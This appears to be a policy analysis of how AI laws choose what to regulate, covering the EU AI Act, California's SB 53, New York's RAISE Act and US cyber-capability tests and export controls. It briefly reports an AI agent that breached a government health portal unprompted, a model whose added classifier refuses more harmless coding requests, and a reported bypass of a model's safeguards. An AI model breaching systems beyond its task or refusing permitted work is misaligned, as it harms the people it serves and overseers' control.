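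A simple example supports both sides. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps, or about 0.8% overall. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four steps, the overall chance doubles to 1.6%, although no step has become easy. But if one of the other steps, such as getting access to a laboratory, succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the same tool still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that their chain combines the practical obstacles, including materials, laboratory access and avoiding detection, into a single step.

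The available evidence suggests that the open version of ESM3 poses a fairly low risk. Hayes and Rives report that the company removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, including those related to viruses and to organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They compared this version with a model trained with the same compute on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, which is no better than a simple table of common substitutions. For other proteins, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Filtering had less effect on predictions of the shapes of viral proteins, lowering the average accuracy score from 0.60 to 0.56.

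Outside scientists who reviewed the release agreed unanimously that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. The company organized that review and ran the tests itself. Executive Order 14110 also warned that people can remove safeguards from a model once its weights are public, and Hayes and Rives do not report testing how well the filtering would withstand such attempts. The filtering, which Qureshi and colleagues don't discuss, makes the open model a weaker example of the danger than they suggest. The model is still a good example of the legal gap, because the company filtered the data voluntarily and another developer could choose not to.

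### Remedies and their cost to research

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- **Designation.** The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and then designate ESM3 as having systemic risk. They consider this the easiest step in the short term.
- **New guidelines.** The Commission could remove the language requirement, or count models that do many tasks within one field. It could do this on its own because the guidelines are not binding.
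- **An amendment.** Legislators could let the Commission designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be the most robust remedy, but also a slow one.
- **Other laws.** The EU could add biological models to its export controls, or write rules for them into its planned Biotech Act. Export controls would not address misuse within the EU.

Designation could make it harder for researchers to use ESM3, because the provider would typically reduce the model's risks by restricting who can use it. A university group that can now download the model and adapt it might have to apply for access instead. Filtering virus data out of a model's training set also makes the model less useful to people who develop vaccines.

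The burden that new guidelines place on developers depends on how the Commission writes them. If it only dropped the language requirement, developers of large weather models might have to show that their models are narrow. A test for breadth within one field would be more precise, but it could also cover widely used tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose status alone carries fairly light duties, so most of the burden would come only if the Commission also found that a model posed systemic risk.

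A separate compute threshold for biology, like the American one, would have to be below 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP to cover the open ESM3. A threshold that low would probably affect many academic groups. It also could not distinguish between the filtered and unfiltered models that Hayes and Rives compared, because both took the same compute to train. A trigger based on training data or test results could tell them apart, and it might not affect most protein research. Regulators would then need enough biological expertise to decide which data or test results are worrying.

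The 2023 order also directed officials to encourage companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and to require federally funded life-science researchers to buy from companies that do. Screening does not depend on the model, so researchers can keep using open models, but a buyer can get around it by finding a supplier that doesn't screen.

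## California's and New York's laws on frontier developers

The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. In the United States, legislators and companies have argued, most clearly in California, over which of the two should trigger a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a compute-based bill there in 2024, partly because it ignored how people would use the models, but signed another a year later. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models.

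### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110, if the computation cost over $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the cost test to keep ordinary models out as computation got cheaper. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a further rule, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

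The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's lack of care led to such harm. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Under the bill, a large model that suggested recipes would have faced the same rules as one that helped run a power station.

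He also objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The two objections require different remedies. A law based on deployment would cover a small model used in a hospital, but it might well miss a biological model like ESM3, which a malicious user could download and run in private.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before his veto. Wiener replied in a statement that voluntary commitments are not enforceable and that the veto left developers of extremely powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

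In June 2025 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics advising the governor, published its recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Legislators cited the report in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and still applies regardless of where a model is deployed. The main change is that it drops the general duty of care and the lawsuits over critical harms, and mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about risk. Newsom apparently found a compute threshold acceptable once the duties attached to it were lighter.

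### What the two laws require

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature on changes that brought the act close to California's law, SB 53, and she signed them in March 2026. The table compares the text of SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) with that of the amended RAISE Act (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

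| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | The same |
| Companies with the full duties | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
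| Time to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | Every two years |

A company above the revenue threshold must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it manages risks from using its models internally, and which test results it would consider too risky, a limit the company sets itself. Before releasing a model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

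Developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic information such as a model's intended uses. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to the larger companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This concern is reasonable, although SB 53 does protect employees who report dangers. New York has done more to prepare for enforcement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services opened registration on November 10. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)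 reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated unit a week later. The Financial Services office can also make further rules on reporting and publication.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. Fines under the EU's rules for general-purpose models can reach 3% of revenue.

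### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would require agencies to win in court or Congress to act.

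Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. The same week, a leading AI developer proposed what it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under this plan Congress would write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop the states from making their own.

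Neither proposal had stopped the state laws by mid-November, when New York was registering developers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. If Congress copied the state laws, it would probably also copy their definition of catastrophic risk and so leave out the same harms.

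### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the duties in both laws concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
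- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose a chatbot built on a covered model has 500 million users, and each year its advice on medicines seriously injures one user in a million. That is 500 people, ten times the number in the definition. But each was injured in a separate conversation, so there was no single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the list of conduct. The company would have all the duties of a large frontier developer, but none would require it to look for these injuries, so the harm is covered but not assessed, in the terms used earlier.

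The wording also matters for harms that are on the list. If an AI agent acting without oversight tricked 6 million people into paying $200 each, the total loss would be $1.2 billion, and the conduct would be theft by false pretense. But the developer could argue that this was 6 million small incidents. An earlier draft would have made that argument much harder. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators narrowed the definition by dropping "scheme, or course of conduct", but they also widened it by lowering the required number of victims, which the draft had set at more than 100.

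Even the draft's wording would probably not have covered thousands of unrelated criminals who each used the same model to steal from a few hundred people, because they would have had no common scheme. Both laws also exclude "the loss of value of equity", which limits their coverage of interaction harms in financial markets. If trading agents with similar flaws all sold at once and share prices fell by $500 billion, the fall would not count as lost property.

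SB 53 and the RAISE Act can therefore miss some of the same harms as the EU's high-risk list, but for different reasons. The EU's high-risk duties are based on one system and its intended purpose. The state laws cover the model behind many products, but they require the developer to look for a single very large event.

A narrow definition does have advantages. Developers can test whether a model helps with a nerve agent more easily than they can measure its effect on public trust. A short list also keeps them from filling their reports with minor risks. And California can deal with other harms separately. Newsom's veto message mentions other AI bills on deepfakes, privacy and disruption of the workforce. However, someone has to notice each problem before the state can pass a law on it. Frontier developers are well placed to do this because they can see how people use their models, but SB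 53 does not require them to look for such problems.

### The case for regulating use

Supporters of use-based rules argue that a model's risk depends mainly on where and how people use it. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a Ford pickup with a Fiat. The pickup is heavier and more powerful, but a careful driver taking it through town at 10 miles an hour is much less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) makes a similar comparison with people.

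Frazier and Reddie also give a technical reason. A model learns patterns from its training data and becomes less reliable on cases unlike that data. A model trained mostly on medical data from North American hospitals may make mistakes with records from a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa. Training compute doesn't measure this mismatch, and the mistakes could be serious even if the model is small. They point out that bias, false answers and disinformation all arise in models far below the usual compute thresholds. They propose that developers disclose what data a model was trained on and which uses it suits, so that an industry body or government agency could rate it, much as video games get age ratings.

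This is a strong argument about everyday harms, and the CV-screening cases support it. A shared hiring model can shut someone out of many jobs even if it is far from the frontier.

Another version of the argument doesn't require a list of uses. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, which Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional before co-writing the Carnegie paper, distinguishes rules on use from rules on conduct. Fraud is a crime whatever tool someone uses, so legislators can update the law on fraud without predicting what people will do with AI. The EU, by contrast, bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, although a teacher may lawfully guess a student's mood from their face. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond replied that the EU example supported his own point that use-based rules reach much further than a compute threshold covering a few laboratories.

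The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also favors rules on conduct. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* argues that the law punishes people who hurt someone with a hammer and does not regulate how companies make hammers. The firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to comply with rules on development, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

Open models are another reason to regulate use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), it cannot recall the copies, but a law against harmful uses still applies to whoever runs them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues in reply that governments can reach the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, though it concedes that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are much harder to reach. Because a published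 model is hard to recall, there is also reason to examine it before publication.

Rules on models may also restrict research and speech. An article in Lawfare warns that *NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision on social media, should make lawmakers cautious about regulating how people create and share models. According to another Lawfare article, a public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla argued that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment because courts have treated source code as speech. Lawyers disagree about whether weights deserve the same protection, since people can read code but not weights.

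These concerns are more serious for a ban or a licensing system than for the two state laws, which let companies publish any model they like. The burden on academic research is also small. At half its top speed, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need nearly eight months to reach 10^26 operations, a run that few universities could afford. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

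### Harm before or outside a regulated use

The comparison with cars leaves out the rules for manufacturers. Governments set speed limits, but they also require manufacturers to fit working brakes, because drivers can't easily check them. The same reasoning applies to a model that learns during training to deceive people since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, its users can rarely detect the problem.

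Some dangers arise before a company has any users. For example, a foreign government could steal an unreleased model, or the method for training one. No one would yet have put the model to a regulated use, and the thief would be unlikely to follow rules on use afterwards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address part of this problem by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Neither law mentions training methods, so their theft is harder to cover.

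A developer can also use a model internally without selling it, for example to write the next model's training code or monitor the company's own security. If the model is unreliable in ways nobody has noticed, it could pass its flaws on to the next model or fail to report an intruder. Most use-based lists would not include these activities. They would cover another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples better, a developer that secretly uses its best model to trade on financial markets, because a rule on trading could apply to the developer as it would to any other trader.

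Agents create a further difficulty because they may do things nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. A list of sensitive purposes does not help much here, since nobody sold the agent to break into portals. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, and suggests that uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

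California's law might not have required a report either. A "critical safety incident" must involve one of the following: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a database of patient records without hurting anyone would normally fit none of these. A law that regulates models rather than uses can cover such an incident, but only if legislators write a reporting duty that includes it.

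### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the main trigger for regulation to be a feature of the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on development, rather than the model or its uses. They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because safety depends on continuing work such as monitoring, security and checks on staff. What a drug maker does after sale does not usually make the drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it is badly run.

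Regulating the company also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, and largely lets the developer decide which changes are substantial. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found.

A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and SB 53 does this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

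SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches by using compute to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue to determine whether it has the full duties. The table shows how the three sets of triggers apply to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Carnegie example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory that spends $5 billion a year trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Full duties | Covered |
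| The same laboratory trains a small but capable model with 2 × 10^25 operations | Model not covered | Model mostly not covered | Covered |
| A start-up with no revenue spends $200 million a year and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Light duties, no civil penalties | Not covered |
| A firm of 30 people spends $40 million a year and trains a dangerous biological model with 6 × 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

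The Carnegie trigger works best in the second case. It covers the laboratory whatever size of model it trains, which addresses the problem of o1-mini. SB 53's whistleblower protections also extend to a frontier developer's smaller models, but the framework the developer publishes only has to address models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The start-up shows a weakness of using money as a trigger. At half the chips' top speed and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, its model would cost about $135 million to train, far less than the Carnegie figure. At that cost, New York's original act would have covered the start-up, because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue (Morrison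 Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Revenue is a good guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a well-funded company can train a powerful model long before it has much revenue.

None of the triggers applies to the firm of 30 people, and better algorithms will probably make such firms more common. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, in three years a developer could use about 6 × 10^24 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

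Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this gap. If only a few smaller firms built such models, legislators could write separate rules for them. If many did, governments might consider restricting who may possess the models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident that governments should protect critical infrastructure against misuse. California's legislators likewise wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

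A trigger based on what a model can do could cover the small firm whatever its budget. But someone would first have to test the model, and a firm with no duties under these laws has little reason to test it or publish the results.

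## The United States' 2026 test of cyber capability

In June 2026, the federal government began to build a capability-based trigger that would test for one ability, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Ten days later, before the test existed, the government used other means to restrict two of the most capable American models.

### A secret threshold and a voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets that level after consulting the National Cyber Director,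 the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework to go with the test. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which might include banks or power companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), points out that the 30 days come before this limited release, so the government could see a model well ahead of the public. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models.

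Developers of covered models are therefore invited, but not legally required, to take part in the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Developers also can't look up the threshold, and Latham & Watkins expects that it may never become public, so a company with a strong model would have to ask whether the model is covered. By contrast, any company can work out whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations.

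The government has withheld much more than the test questions. Keeping those secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models on public questions and a public test built around unrepaired software flaws would help attackers. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in November the government declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

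### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter came after Amazon researchers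 reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The government has said little in public about its reasons. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mayer Brown reports that the department based the letter on two legal powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

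The firm thinks the models' reported abilities give that second concern a factual basis, but it says that requiring a license for every foreign person in the world is unprecedented. The Commerce Department had also advised since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

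Anthropic says the government overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the reported weakness as narrow and says that other companies' public models could do the same things. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It later ran its own tests and found that several less capable models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report, though it had an obvious interest in that outcome. Anthropic still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

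On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls after the company added safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1 and now refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

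The underlying model was as capable in July as in early June, and only the safeguards around Fable 5 had changed. The controls were therefore a response to doubt about safeguards more than to measured capability. They also harmed security, because partners using Mythos 5 for defense lost access to it for two weeks.

### Licensing in practice

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objected that the government had not published the order and that nobody could tell why it had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February.

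That suspicion became a little less convincing on June 26, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as evidence of an industry-wide policy. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on July 8. Conner argues that the president now decides when companies may release their best models, without authority from Congress, and worries that he could favor a company his family has invested in or give one political party early access before an election.

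These examples of abuse are hypothetical, and the Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes the administration. But it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review, which is fairly close to what Anthropic asked for. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues more broadly that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security.

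After June, the review is hard to see as truly voluntary, because a developer that declines it now knows that the Commerce Department may send it a letter. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that supporters of use-based rules want to protect developers from burdensome licensing regimes. The events of June suggest that the fear of such regimes was realistic, although the license requirement came from a 2018 export law rather than an AI law.

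### One assistant for repair and attack

Suppose a hospital programmer asks a coding assistant to find the security flaws in the hospital's booking system, and a thief who has a copy of the code asks it to do the same. Both use the product in the same way until they have the answer. The programmer then repairs the flaws, while the thief uses them to steal patient records.

Classifying AI by use does not help much here. Coding assistants are not among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and the provider's intended purpose is to help people write software, whoever the customer is. A ban like the EU's on nudification systems would not fit either, because a fake nude is harmful in itself, whereas the hospital needs a list of security flaws.

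Anthropic treats requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous. Fable 5's classifiers block them, along with a margin of probably harmless requests. If a company that can read the request often cannot tell a defender from an attacker, a regulator who sees only the product's sales material has even less information to judge by.

Criminal law does distinguish between the programmer and the thief. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecution comes after the theft, and works only if the police can identify and arrest the thief. A capability trigger could apply before anyone has the model. Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders, however, and the same order encourages agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

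### A network that one generation of models could not break into

The best public evidence on how fast this ability is growing comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

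That range represents a small, weakly defended company. The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

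Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with about $50 of computing. It also describes the test conditions:

- AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A setup error gave the model a head start.

The results therefore do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Testing without safeguards still makes sense for a capability trigger, because someone could steal the model or get around its safeguards. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation, since alert staff might notice an intruder and shut it out.

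*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The results of another set of tests were less dramatic. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, compared the same two generations in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its FrontierCyber tests measure whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and its CyScenarioBench measures whether they can carry out an attack from planning to completion.

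| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | No successes | No successes |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

A government's choice of test may matter more than where it sets its threshold. Zero Energy would show a regulator a sudden change between the two models, while FrontierCyber would show scores roughly doubling on the Medium and Hard levels and no progress on the Elite level. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, which suggests that the people who grade the challenges can't yet judge well which ones are difficult for models.

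The government delayed GPT-5.6 in June, and the Sol version of that model later failed Zero Energy. The delay may still have been necessary, since many real networks are easier to break into than Zero Energy. But the result shows that outsiders can conclude little about a secret threshold from the models that officials hold back.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies had capability thresholds before the government did. A company typically names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count in which nine of twelve companies' safety policies had such thresholds.

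OpenAI has two levels for cyber capability. The higher one, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It tightened its security, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

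OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, which is a sensible way to handle uncertain test results. It took these steps almost four months before AISI published results that fit the definition of "Critical" fairly well.

Other companies set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm a model adds through high-impact cyberattacks, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared the policies. They describe the effect in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and OpenAI applied its "High" level, with extra safeguards. Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 in a later evaluation, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. A company can still take precautions without a threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted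 Mythos 5 to selected partners, but outsiders have less basis for holding it accountable.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects this acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

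A threshold based on expectations gives a company time to prepare, which is valuable if the next model could be much more capable. But a forecast is harder for an outside evaluator to check than a test, which can be repeated. A company that wanted to avoid new obligations could forecast less progress. Legislators who adopted this kind of threshold would probably have to require companies to show the data behind their forecasts.

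Public law does little to make these thresholds consistent. California's SB 53 lets each large developer set its own, and the EU can designate models by capability but has not named a benchmark.

### Turning test scores into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies. To compare thresholds that companies have worded differently, they convert each model's abilities into the extra harm that it could be expected to cause in a year. For each type of attack:

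extra harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Values marked 1 are for the case where attackers have the model, and values marked 0 are for the case where they do not.

Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year on small businesses, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The annual harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. An analyst would repeat this for every type of attack and add up the results.

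The researchers also multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a public service, lower if the company vets its customers, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. With a factor of 0.1, the $125 million in the example would fall to $12.5 million. It could therefore be acceptable to give a few vetted partners access to a model that would be unacceptable to release for download.

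Cyber ranges provide evidence for P. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which the researchers treat as a success rate of about 60% for that kind of attack. They combine such results with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On these assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring this below $1 billion, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

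The researchers rightly call these numbers illustrative. The exposure factors are their own guesses. The estimate of current harm from cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result changes in proportion, so the low end would give about $13.6 billion. They also count no benefit from defenders who use AI, although the hospital programmer's assistant prevents attacks too. They calculate that if defenders canceled out all the extra harm from phishing and other simple attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion holds under both changes, but it still depends on their assumption about how much AI will increase attacks.

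The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because the California and New York laws use that figure to define catastrophic risk from a single incident. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from simple attacks, most of them small. The calculation therefore counts aggregate harm that those laws leave out, which is arguably its most useful feature.

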